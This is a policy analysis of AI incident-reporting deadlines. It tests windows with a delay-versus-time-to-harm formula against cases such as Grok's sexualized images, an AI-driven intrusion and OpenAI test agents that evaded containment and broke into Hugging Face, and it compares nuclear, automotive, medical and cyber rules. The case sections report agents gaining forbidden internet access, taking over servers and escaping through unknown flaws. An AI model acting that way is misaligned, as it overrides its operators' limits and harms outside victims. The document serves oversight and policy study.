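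The strongest case for a serious incident is Grok's images of undressed people, which could count as an infringement of fundamental rights. Conger and colleagues cite an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate that these included more than 23,000 sexualized images of children. The EU's code of practice allows 15 days to report such an incident, so a company that became aware of the problem on December 31 would have had until January 15, a day after X announced its wider restrictions.

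## Calculate whether a report can arrive before the harm is done

A 15-day deadline would have been a day too long for Grok's images, and in some other cases even an immediate report would have been too late. You can tell these two kinds of incident apart by adding up four delays and comparing the sum with the time to harm.

### The test

A report can prevent most of the harm only if

D + T + W + R < H

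| Symbol | Meaning | Hours in the freight company example |
|---|---|---|
| D | Detection delay, from the first harmful action until someone notices | 59 |
| T | Time to the trigger, from detection until the reporting window starts | 81 |
| W | The part of the window that the developer uses before it reports | 24 |
| R | The recipient's time to act, from the report until the recipient's action stops the harm | 67 |
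| H | Time to harm, from the first harmful action until most of the damage is done | 4 |

The four delays in the freight company example add up to 231 hours and the time to harm is 4 hours, so the report would arrive long after the harm was done.

W can be much shorter than the law allows, but whoever sets a deadline should probably assume that companies will use the whole window. R includes the time it takes to read the report, decide what to do and do it. If the recipient can't stop the harm and can't reach anyone who can, R is infinite and no window is short enough. D is negative if someone notices the problem before it hurts anyone.

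H needs care when it comes from a real case, because someone has usually stopped the harm early. Hugging Face stopped the break-in to its systems after 2.4 days, so a report would have had to arrive before then to make any difference.

### How much harm a report can still prevent

Passing or failing the test is a crude result, since a report that arrives halfway through can still prevent the second half. Let A stand for the whole sum, D + T + W + R. If harm builds up at a constant rate and stops at H, then

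avoidable share = 1 − A/H

and the share is zero once A exceeds H. For Grok's nine days (216 hours) of sexualized images, a shutdown at hour 72 gives 1 − 72/216, or 67%. With steady growth, every hour saved is worth the same (about half a percentage point here), whichever of the four delays it comes from.

Harm that spreads from victim to victim behaves differently. It doubles at regular intervals at first, because each new victim can pass it on, and levels off as it runs out of new victims. The usual model for this is the logistic curve. Suppose there is one victim at the start, the number initially doubles about every d hours, and K is the ceiling, meaning the largest number of victims the attack could ever reach. Then

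victims at time A = K × 2^(A/d) ÷ (K − 1 + 2^(A/d))

avoidable share = (K − 1) ÷ (K − 1 + 2^(A/d))

This example uses an invented attack with a doubling time of six hours. It assumes that detection, the trigger and the recipient take no time, which gives reporting the best possible chance and makes A equal to the reporting window. Without a ceiling, the attack would double 4 times in 24 hours (16-fold growth), 12 times in 72 hours (4,096-fold) and 60 times in 15 days (about 10^18-fold). Starting from one person, it would reach everyone on Earth in a little over eight days, so a 15-day report would arrive after the attack had hit any realistic ceiling.

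| Ceiling (K) | Avoidable share at 24 hours | At 72 hours | At 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 victims | 98% | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 victims | 99.8% | 71% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 victims | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 0% |

The 72-hour column depends heavily on the ceiling. A 72-hour report comes too late for most of the victims if the attack can only reach 1,000 organizations, but in time for almost all of them if it can reach a million. (In the second case it still comes after about 4,100 organizations have been hit, so the percentage shouldn't be the only figure anyone looks at.)

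Shortening the reporting window helps most when detection is neither very fast nor very slow. With a ceiling of 10,000, cutting the window from 72 hours to 24 raises the avoidable share from 71% to 99.8% if somebody notices the attack at once. If detection takes two days, the same cut raises it from 1% to 71%. If detection takes five days, the avoidable share is less than 0.1% with either window.

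Six hours is a slow doubling time for a computer worm. Code Red infections doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate they would double about 39 times in a day, so even a report filed at 24 hours would have arrived after infections had leveled off.

Real growth is also less smooth than the formula. METR found that within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the message board that agents used in the Hugging Face attack. If their number had kept doubling at that rate, all of the roughly 1,200 agents would have joined in less than twice the time. It took days, partly because many of the agents didn't exist yet. OpenAI launched more on July 10 and 11, which raised the maximum number in steps, and activity fell once many runs had ended. The logistic formula is therefore best for checking whether a reporting window is far too long for a report to arrive before the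 harm is done. Daily counts of the harm are more reliable where they exist.

### Twelve deadlines for the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face case has enough published times to test all three windows. The reporting window could have started at four points, depending on how a law defines the trigger:

- the alert of June 27 about agents scanning OpenAI's research network
- the security incident that OpenAI opened on July 5 at 19:50 UTC, after the outage
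- the alert of July 19 at 12:03
- the attribution on July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in

The compromise lasted from 04:38 on July 11 to 14:14 on July 13. We assume that a duty to report applied and that OpenAI used the whole reporting window each time.

| Window starts (UTC) | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27, no time published | June 28: before | June 30: before | July 12: during |
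| July 5, 19:50 | July 6, 19:50: before | July 8, 19:50: before | July 20, 19:50: after |
| July 19, 12:03 | July 20, 12:03: after | July 22, 12:03: after | August 3, 12:03: after |
| July 20, no time published | July 21: after | July 23: after | August 4: after |

Four of the twelve deadlines fall before the compromise, one during it and seven after.

The 24-hour and 72-hour windows both end before the compromise only if they start at either of the first two points. The 15-day window never ends before it. Replacing a 15-day window with a 72-hour one could therefore have moved the deadline ahead of the compromise in this case, while shortening it from 72 hours to 24 would only have given the recipient more time to act.

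When the reporting period starts matters more than how long it lasts. By July 19 the break-in had been over for almost six days, so even a report sent within a minute of the alert would have been too late to limit it.

Most of the damage had probably happened by the July 12 deadline, so the deadline looks like only a partial success. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes the victim's own reconstruction, reports that one stolen credential opened several internal clusters at 22:43 on July 11. That was before the deadline, whatever time of day the June alert came. The same summary lists 7,677 recovered actions on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. Depending on the hour the report was due, between 9% and 40% of those actions came after the deadline. They included the theft of the source code at 00:50 on July 13, which a recipient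 of the report would have had between 50 minutes and 25 hours to prevent.

Whether a report filed by one of the four early deadlines would help depends on how quickly the recipient acts. The two deadlines that start on June 27 leave between 10 and 13 days before the first exposure. The July 6 deadline leaves 4 days and 9 hours, and the July 8 deadline leaves 2 days and 9 hours. If the recipient took the full 7 days that draft EU guidance allows authorities, only the two that start on June 27 would leave enough time. The July 8 deadline also falls almost 20 hours after the agents got back onto the internet.

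### Reasons to doubt the four early deadlines

The table makes reporting look more useful than it would probably have been.

First, the early signals may not have met any legal threshold. California officials judged that even the completed break-in fell below their state's threshold, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds it unclear whether any of the three state laws covered it. If no reporting duty applies, T is infinite, so the length of the window doesn't matter.

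Arnold and Llerena object to thresholds that depend on deception or increased catastrophic risk. A company often can't tell whether an event meets them until someone investigates, and a report is meant to produce that information. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected, show dangerous capabilities or reveal security failures. Under that rule, the takeover OpenAI found on July 5 would probably qualify. The June 27 alert is less certain, because the on-call staff had decided the test could continue.

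California has one reporting channel that doesn't depend on harm. Large frontier developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The first clear signal in this case came on May 26, 45 days before Hugging Face lost any data. A quarterly summary would have had roughly an even chance of falling within those 45 days, and OpenAI might not have considered the signal worth including.

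Second, OpenAI had already applied fixes on July 5 and 6. A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 on July 6, and at 12:56 that day three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. An honest report filed at 19:50 would have described a serious problem that seemed to be solved. The agents escaped two days later through a different flaw that nobody knew about. The report would have been about a server, but its recipient would have needed to ask why the agents kept looking for ways out.

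Third, nobody knows what a recipient would have done. The most useful response would have been to ask OpenAI to keep the hacking tests paused, but OpenAI restarted them on July 7, one day after the earliest deadline counted from the July 5 incident. To warn Hugging Face, someone would have had to guess that it was the target. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports do little good if they stay in a state agency with limited authority, and they expect the federal government to lead on national security.

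A recipient might also have had many similar reports to sort through. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the state's attorney general filed in November, alleging that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident had produced a report in June and July, an official would have had to pick out the one that was about to matter, with less information than OpenAI's staff had. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If that is true, asking the company for more details might have taken longer than the recipient had.

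Arnold and Llerena suggest that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow for more relaxed reporting timelines, so that the company can concentrate on fixing the problem. The calculation supports this for a window that starts on July 19 or 20, at least for the damage to Hugging Face, though the agents were still active in OpenAI's own systems on July 19. It doesn't support this for a window that starts on July 5, because a report filed at a 72-hour deadline would arrive before the break-in, while one filed at a 15-day deadline would arrive a week after it.

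### One cyberattack and one update

On May 10, 2026, an attacker broke into a programming notebook reachable from the internet, and an AI agent carried out the rest of the attack. Sysdig, a security vendor that observed the intrusion, says an internal database had been fully copied less than an hour after the first break-in. The final step took less than two minutes. The attacker also spread 12 requests across 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds, which defeats monitoring that looks at each address separately.

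H is therefore under one hour. Even if the victim had noticed at once and the report had gone out in the same minute, the recipient would have had less than an hour to stop the attack, so no reporting window can be short enough to protect the first victim.

The result can change when the harm includes later victims. For the group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, H is 96 hours. If the harm grows steadily over that time, even a sum of 72 hours leaves 25% of it avoidable. Whoever applies the test should decide beforehand whether to protect the first victim or later ones.

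For OpenAI's GPT-4o update, H is about five days. D is about one day, measured to the first public complaint, and R is at least one day, because the rollback alone took that long. If the complaint had triggered a 24-hour reporting window, D, the window and R would have added up to three days, and the steady-growth formula gives an avoidable share of 40%. With a 72-hour window, the total is five days and the avoidable share is zero.

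But a single complaint on X is a weak reason to start the reporting window. OpenAI concluded that something was wrong on Sunday, two days later. If the window starts then, even a 24-hour deadline brings the sum to five days, and the report prevents none of the harm. The 40% also depends on an authority reading the report on a Saturday and ordering a rollback immediately, which seems very optimistic.

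### Which delay to shorten

Rearranging the test gives the longest window that would still work:

longest useful window = H − D − T − R

If the result is zero or negative, no deadline can help and the problem lies in one of the other delays. If it is positive but shorter than the legal window, the law allows the report to arrive too late, and lawmakers could prevent harm by shortening the window. If it is longer than the legal window, the report arrives in time anyway and a shorter deadline only adds some margin.

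At Hugging Face, loss of control over the servers took about 24 hours. Counting from July 5, D was about minus five days and nine hours, so the longest useful reporting window was about six days and nine hours, minus the recipient's time to act. That rules out a 15-day deadline but not a 72-hour one, so the limiting factor is the length of the reporting window. Counting from the July 19 alert, the longest useful window was about minus seven days, so the limiting factor is detection, which came too late for any deadline to help.

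Detection is usually the limiting factor for ordinary intrusions too. Victims typically notice after about two weeks, while AI-assisted attackers need a few hours. Better monitoring may not require new tools. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company didn't connect the signals or give the alerts the right priority.

The trigger is the limiting factor when the company has the facts but its lawyers or executives haven't classified them yet. In the freight company example, waiting for that classification took 48 of the 231 hours, twice as long as the developer then took to report. The recipient is the limiting factor when the report goes to an office that nobody staffs at weekends, or one with no power over the system.

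The inputs are usually uncertain, so it makes sense to run the calculation twice, with the best plausible values and then the worst. If both results are negative, arguing about whether the window should be 24 or 72 hours is a waste of time. If one is positive, the window might matter, and it's worth finding out which input makes the difference. Lawmakers set the window directly, and they can also change the trigger by rewording it and R by choosing who receives the report. They have the least control over D, although they could require monitoring.

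### Who can still act

Who can still intervene changes quickly after the first harmful action. Each time below assumes that someone has already noticed the problem.

- At one hour, automatic controls and on-call staff at the developer, the victim or the hosting company can cut off access. An official could help only by answering a phone and having the power to act at once.
- At one day, the developer can still shut down the agents, close accounts and cancel stolen credentials. OpenAI's responders needed about half a day after the July 19 alert to begin clearing out what the agents had built. In the first hours of July 20, they disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Likely next victims can disconnect exposed systems, and the police can protect someone in immediate danger.
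- At three days, the maker of a flawed program can still work on a fix, and organizations further down an attacker's list can still change their passwords. An authority can order a company to switch off a feature that keeps causing harm, as with Grok's images. Customers of the first victim can protect themselves even later. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens five days after the first exposure, before it knew whose agents had attacked it.
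- At fifteen days, organizations that haven't patched the flaw can still do so, and victims of espionage may still have intruders to remove. Other developers can search their own logs for the same behavior. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), though they may have started looking for other reasons. The original developer may have work left as well. OpenAI shut down one last version from the same family of research models on July 29, 18 days after Hugging Face's servers first exposed data.

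## Check how early and complete reports have worked in other industries

Nuclear plants, carmakers, banks and makers of medical devices report incidents to regulators under rules that don't depend on AI law. The deadline for a first report ranges from one hour to 30 days. Experience in these industries gives a fair idea of what early notices cost, why companies withdraw some of them and how late reports can be, but very little evidence about whether faster reports reduce harm.

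| Rules | What starts the window | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, events short of an emergency | The event | 1, 4 or 8 hours | For most events, a written report within 60 days of discovery |
| US automated driving, worst crashes, until June 2025 | Notice of the crash | 1 day | Update on the tenth day |
| US automated driving, worst crashes, since June 2025 | Notice of the crash | 5 days | Tenth-day update dropped |
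| EU medical devices | Awareness | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | Complete report if the first was incomplete |
| US medical devices (manufacturers) | Awareness | 30 days for most events | Supplement if new facts emerge |
| EU cybersecurity (NIS2) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller notification at 72 hours; final report one month after that |
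| EU financial sector (DORA) | Classification as a major incident | 4 hours, and normally no later than 24 hours after awareness | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; final report one month later |
| EU personal data (GDPR) | Awareness of a breach | 72 hours | Missing details in stages |
| US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA, not yet in force) | Reasonable belief; payment of a ransom | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Supplement if new facts emerge |

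### Nuclear power

Of these rules, the nuclear ones have the shortest deadlines and the longest record. In February 1980, less than a year after the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told plants to report 12 types of significant event within an hour. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* describes how the agency later cut some categories and sorted events short of an emergency into groups with deadlines of 1, 4 and 8 hours. For example, plants must report an unplanned activation of the system that shuts down the reactor within 4 hours, and the transport of a radioactively contaminated person to a hospital within 8 hours.

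Most of these events also require a detailed written report within 60 days. *Petition for Rulemaking and Rulemaking Plan on Immediate Notification Requirements* (Doane, 2020) explains that the NRC wants both because the early notice lets it act at once to protect the public or answer people who are worried, while the written report gives a fuller account of the event. Plant operators seem to use the two in the same way. In comments to the NRC, several listed the written reports among their main sources for learning from other plants' experience and said that losing the early notices would not hurt them.

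The early notices take little work. The NRC estimates in its analysis that a notice takes 4 hours and a 60-day report takes 80, or about $500 and $10,000 at the labor rate it uses. (One table in the analysis lists 100 hours for a notice, but the total in the same table implies roughly 8.) An older NRC estimate was 1.5 hours for a telephone notice and 50 for a written report. In both estimates, the complete report takes at least 20 times as long. The NRC's categories add up to about 3.6 notices per reactor per year, so a plant spends perhaps two working days per reactor on them each year.

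Some early notices turn out to be wrong, and plants can retract them. The NRC's analysis gives no overall retraction rate. It says only that retractions have become less common in the categories it wants to abolish. For emergencies, which have their own notices, there is a small count in Operations Support Services' *2020 U.S. Nuclear Power Industry Emergency Classification Notifications* (2021), a contractor's report based on NRC records. Power reactors sent seven emergency notices in 2020 and later withdrew two:

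- In February, the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee reported a fire after staff saw smoke coming from an electrical cabinet. When the fire brigade got into the room, it found no flames, only an overheated transformer.
- In October, the Monticello plant in Minnesota reported a security event because a helicopter had hovered over the site for about 10 minutes. The crew was inspecting power lines for another utility, which the plant confirmed within six hours.

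Two more of the seven notices came from plants with older criteria for declaring an emergency, and the newer criteria would probably not have required them. That leaves three notices. Seven is far too few for a reliable rate, but both withdrawn notices were reasonable when the plants sent them, and a regulator that wants reports of real fires within an hour will also receive some about transformers that are only smoking.

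Some questions take much longer to settle. On April 19, 2018, the Watts Bar nuclear plant reported that its limits on gas in the pipes of its emergency cooling system might not be strict enough. It withdrew the notice on June 5, according to an NRC event report (2018). If the rules had let the plant wait until it was sure, the NRC would not have known about the possible weakness for those 47 days.

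The NRC considered extending the deadlines so that plants could discover that some reports were unnecessary before sending them, but it expected this to save little work. Better criteria seem to have helped more. Operations Support Services counted nine emergency notices in 2020, including two from small research reactors, compared with a benchmark of about 33 a year. It attributes the drop mainly to the industry's newer criteria.

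How quickly the recipient acts matters as well. Plants phone an NRC operations center whose officers are always on call. The officers alert the NRC's staff, and the notice normally appears on the NRC's public website by the next business day, according to Furstenau's *Proposed Rule* (2024). An 8-hour deadline would be of little use if the recipient acted as slowly as Services Australia, which took more than a day to start assessing OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

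Even so, the NRC's staff has come to doubt that it needs all these notices. In 2018, the industry's trade association asked it to abolish all non-emergency notices, because plants already voluntarily tell the NRC's on-site inspectors about these events. Doane rejected that argument because the inspectors aren't always available, and because a company can change or abandon a voluntary practice without asking the NRC, which couldn't enforce it. (The same objection applies to voluntary disclosure by AI developers.) But in June 2024 the staff proposed dropping six kinds of notice, about 70% of the total, that it considered unimportant for safety, unlikely to need quick action or available from other sources.

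The expected net benefit was $3.7 million in present value across all US reactors until the last one closes, around 2085. Plants would save about $2,800 per reactor per year before discounting. These sums are tiny for a nuclear plant, so cost alone is a weak argument against early notices. One staff member formally objected that the NRC would lose track of events and that the work would shift to the resident inspectors. Another wanted to keep several notices but allow more than 8 hours for some of them.

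AI developers could probably not match these speeds yet. The NRC's cost estimate assigns 70% of the plants' work to reactor operators, the rest to technical staff and managers, and none to lawyers. Operators can do this work because they can see many of the triggers, such as a pump starting or an ambulance leaving. It is much harder to judge whether a model's deception has materially increased catastrophic risk. A nuclear event also happens at a known plant with a known operator, so nobody spends days on attribution. AI incident notices should have a similarly low cost only if lawmakers choose triggers that engineers can recognize without a legal opinion.

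### Automated driving

While the nuclear industry was asking for fewer notices, the US road safety regulator NHTSA was giving companies more time to report crashes. Since 2021, it has required them to report crashes involving automated driving systems, or driver assistance systems that steer and control speed under human supervision. For the worst crashes, companies originally had to report within one day of hearing about the crash and update the report on the tenth day.

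NHTSA has relaxed the one-day deadline twice. In 2023, it gave companies five days to report automated driving crashes in which a vehicle needed towing or an airbag deployed, provided nobody went to the hospital and no pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was involved (Ballard Spahr, 2023). On June 16, 2025, it extended the five-day deadline to the most serious crashes, including fatal ones. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the old and new requirements.

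The agency said it wanted to streamline reporting and focus on critical safety information, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework*. The change was part of a wider policy of encouraging automated vehicles. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that companies no longer have to file at least one report every month or report a crash that another company has already reported.

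None of these aims implies that the one-day reports were inaccurate. Under the old rule, companies described the same crash on day one and again on day ten, so comparing the two reports could show how often the first was wrong about the injuries, the speed or the role of the software. NHTSA has archived the older data, but nobody seems to have used such a comparison to justify the change. The move from one day to five is therefore evidence of what a regulator and an industry preferred rather than of how well one-day reports work.

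Ending duplicate reporting also has a drawback, because a rule that accepts only one report per incident removes the chance to check one account against another. NHTSA warns users of its data that several companies sometimes reported the same crash with different values. Such duplicates make crashes harder to count, but the conflicting values also show that at least one report is wrong. For the Hugging Face break-in, the times could be checked because both the victim and the developer gave accounts.

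A longer deadline also does nothing about crashes that companies never report. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the program, which advisers to the incoming administration had reportedly wanted to abolish. But it criticized the new order for exempting some crashes and doing little about underreporting.

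NHTSA collects the reports to track trends, identify risks and help develop performance standards, and four extra days make little difference to that work. Even an instant report can't help the people in a crash, which is over in seconds. The delay matters more if the same software fault could cause another crash that week, since every car in a fleet may run the same version. A fault in an AI model with millions of users could also recur within days, so NHTSA's five-day deadline is a poor precedent for incidents that are likely to repeat quickly.

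### Medical devices

The EU's rules for medical devices use the same three time limits as Article 73 of the AI Act. A manufacturer has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health. The AI Act's drafters may well have taken the limits from these rules. They are less suited to an AI agent that gets into a new network every few hours than to a product that injures patients one at a time and that the manufacturer can trace by serial number.

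The best data on lateness come from the United States, where medical device manufacturers usually have 30 days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined the dates of reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. According to *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, in Becker's Hospital Review, there were more than 4.4 million reports, of which 13,587 involved deaths, 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions.

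Manufacturers filed 13.6% of the device adverse event reports late, or about 600,000. The figure of nearly a third often given in news coverage includes reports with missing or invalid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Some of those may have been on time, so the true share of late reports is between 13.6% and almost 30%.

Manufacturers sent 9.1% of all reports more than 180 days after learning of the event, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). These made up two-thirds of the late reports. Cutting the deadline from 30 days to 15 would do little to speed up reports from a company that already misses it by five months.

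Late reporting was also concentrated. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. Without those, late reports would have made up only about 6% of the total. This suggests that a regulator could achieve more by pursuing a few companies than by shortening everyone's deadline. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a single unreliable company could distort the record even more. But a regulator can identify late reporters only if each report includes both the date the company learned of the event and the date it filed the report.

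A high volume of reports can also delay action. The FDA received about 3,600 of these reports a day, and nearly two-thirds described malfunctions rather than deaths or injuries. No staff of a plausible size could read that many closely, so a report that arrives on time can still have no effect for months. AI developers will file far fewer reports at today's thresholds. If lawmakers lowered the thresholds to include near misses, the authorities would need a way to pick out the urgent reports.

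These reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm, blaming the device and telling the manufacturer. An editorial published with the study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), argues that safety ultimately requires active surveillance, which means searching data from ordinary medical visits for signs of trouble. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the review of past runs through which OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

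### Cybersecurity and personal data

EU cybersecurity law has gone furthest in splitting incident reports into stages. Under the NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy, transport and health care, an organization must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The warning has to include little more than whether the organization suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. An initial assessment of severity and impact is due at 72 hours, and a final report on the likely cause and the measures taken is due a month after that.

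NIS2 also sets a time limit for the recipient. The authority or response team should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and give advice if the organization asks for it. Under the AI Act, authorities have up to 7 days to take measures after receiving a report.

These reports come from the victim, who doesn't have to know whose AI was involved. In the freight company example, the medical supplier heard about the missing delivery on Monday at 08:00. If NIS2 had applied to the supplier and the incident had counted as significant, its early warning would have been due on Tuesday at 08:00, 83 hours after the first harmful action. The developer's report came at hour 164. The warning would still have been too late for most of the canceled deliveries, but other suppliers could have learned of the problem more than three days earlier. However, only the developer's later report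 could have identified the developer.

Some AI incidents may fall under the faster rules anyway. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes a proposal for sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure under NIS2. Companies in those sectors would use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights and report everything else under the sector's rules. A provider in the energy sector could then have to send a warning within 24 hours instead of a report within 2 days.

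DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, sets even shorter deadlines, but slow classification can extend them from hours to days. A bank must report within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If it classifies the incident late, however, it gets another 4 hours from that point. Suppose a bank becomes aware of an incident on Monday at 09:00. If it classifies the incident at 13:00, the notice is due at 17:00 that day. If it doesn't classify it until Wednesday at 09:00, the notice is due at 13:00 on Wednesday. A slow determination might delay reports in a similar way under New York's AI law.

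DORA has applied only since January 2025, and EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, so neither has a long record. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It requires companies to tell the authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Companies can supply details later and must give reasons if they miss the deadline. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for breaches likely to pose a high risk. The higher risk threshold would probably reduce the number of notices more than the longer deadline would, because companies given an extra day would still have to report minor breaches.

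There is even less evidence from the United States. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but the duty to report can't start until CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issues a final rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for finalizing it (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding then delayed meetings with industry (Nextgov, 2026, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*). The rule reached the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

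The delay in the final rule has little to do with the 72-hour reporting deadline. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) points out that the statute sets both this deadline and the 24-hour deadline for ransom payments, so CISA can't change them. CISA can decide much of who has to report and which incidents count. Many companies asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that the national cyber director gave assurances that the final rule will fit existing requirements, but the rule's text was still not public when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October.

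More than four and a half years after Congress chose a 72-hour window in CIRCIA, nobody knows how well companies will meet it. New York and Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents, and Illinois's reasonable-belief trigger closely resembles CIRCIA's. Neither state can cite CIRCIA as proof that a 72-hour deadline with this kind of trigger works.

### Whether faster reports reduce harm

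Evidence on whether earlier reports reduce harm is scarce. Everhart and colleagues measured how late reports were, not whether the delays harmed patients. The nuclear figures cover cost, frequency and a few retractions. NHTSA and the European Commission have relaxed deadlines, or proposed to, without a public estimate of how much harm the shorter deadlines had prevented.

The NRC came closest to addressing the question. According to its analysis, dropping the six kinds of notice would not affect public health. The agency's staff made this judgment about notices they had already picked out as unimportant, so it isn't evidence about the ones they kept. CISA is more optimistic about early reports in general. Mascellino quotes one of its officials as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". A report could plausibly help in this way, but to show how often that happens,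 CISA would have to count the warnings it sent and the attacks they stopped.

Such a study would be difficult. Companies probably report their worst incidents fastest, so a simple comparison could show more harm after early reports than after late ones, even if every early report had helped. Researchers would also have to estimate what would have happened without the report, which is hard when the company, its customers and the police are all responding at once.

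Researchers have a better chance of measuring a deadline's effect when the rules change, because the change applies to serious and minor cases alike. They could check whether NHTSA opened investigations later, or companies fixed their software later, after the deadline for reporting the worst crashes went from one day to five in June 2025. The three state AI laws will be less helpful, despite their different deadlines, because the same few developers will often have to report the same incident under all of them. A developer that has already prepared a report for New York has little reason to wait another 12 days to send it to California.

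## Decide what to report early and what to leave for the complete report

Several of these industries require a short notice first and a full account weeks later. Lawmakers who want the same for AI must decide what starts the reporting window, what the early notice must contain and what the developer must report afterward. A company that writes its own reporting procedure has to make the same decisions.

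### Choose the trigger

The reporting window can start when staff suspect an incident, when they have facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred, when someone formally determines that one occurred, or when an investigation establishes the cause. Current AI laws use versions of all four. The table shows how far apart these starting points would have been in the Hugging Face case, under a hypothetical law that covers agents breaking out of a test even if nobody outside the company suffers harm.

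| Trigger | Likely start | Calendar days from Hugging Face's first loss of data (July 11) | False alarms | How a developer can delay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | About May 26, when a team saw an agent with forbidden internet access | 46 days before | Many | Monitor less, or keep doubts out of writing |
| Reasonable belief | July 5, when responders found a takeover of an internal server | 6 days before | Some | Leave the facts scattered among teams, or dispute when they were sufficient |
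| Formal determination | No published date; probably July 20 at the earliest | At least 9 days after | Few | Postpone the meeting |
| Established cause | Between July 20 and August 26, when OpenAI published its technical report | 9 to 46 days after | Almost none | Leave the investigation open |

If the law covered only harm to outsiders, OpenAI would not have had a reasonable belief until July 20 either. An early trigger therefore achieves little when the threshold requires harm to have already happened.

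A formal determination or an established cause is a poor trigger for an early notice because the developer controls when it reaches either. Developers would also have an incentive to investigate slowly, since those that investigate quickly would have to report sooner. Either trigger could still start the deadline for the complete report, as long as the law adds an outer limit.

If companies must report as soon as they suspect an incident, they will find it hard to delay, but they will also send many notices about events that turn out not to be incidents. US federal agencies already work with a fairly low trigger. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require civilian agencies to notify CISA of events that "actually or imminently" jeopardize their information or systems, and of imminent threats to violate security policies. But agencies have less to fear from lawsuits than companies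 do, so this is weak evidence that companies would report as readily.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, explains the trade-off with an analogy to corporate cybersecurity. If a company defines an incident too narrowly, it misses attacks, and if it defines one too widely, its security team does unnecessary work. If the definition is too complicated, attackers can keep doing damage while the company works out whether the event counts. The state laws' deception category seems to have this last problem, since someone has to decide whether a model's behavior materially increased catastrophic risk.

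Reasonable belief therefore seems the best trigger for an early notice, but only if engineers can recognize the events that count. A law could list them:

- An agent reaches a network or account that its operator meant to keep it out of.
- An agent gains administrator rights that nobody gave it.
- An agent tampers with its own logs or monitoring.
- The developer closes a customer's account because the customer used the model to attack someone.
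- The developer withdraws an update because it put users in danger.

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA offer wording for the first three. A control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside, and a near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The takeover of July 5 would almost certainly have been a control incident. But the agencies' definition excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, so a law that copied it would miss most of the cyberattacks described earlier. The definition also wasn't written for faulty updates.

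*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* instead suggests that developers write a "national security case" for each system before deploying it, then report any event that weakens a claim in the case. If OpenAI had claimed that test agents could not reach the internet, the events of May 26 would have contradicted that claim clearly enough that no one would have needed legal advice to recognize it. But developers could write vague claims that are hard to contradict. OpenAI also never meant to deploy the main model behind the break-in, so it might not have written a case for it.

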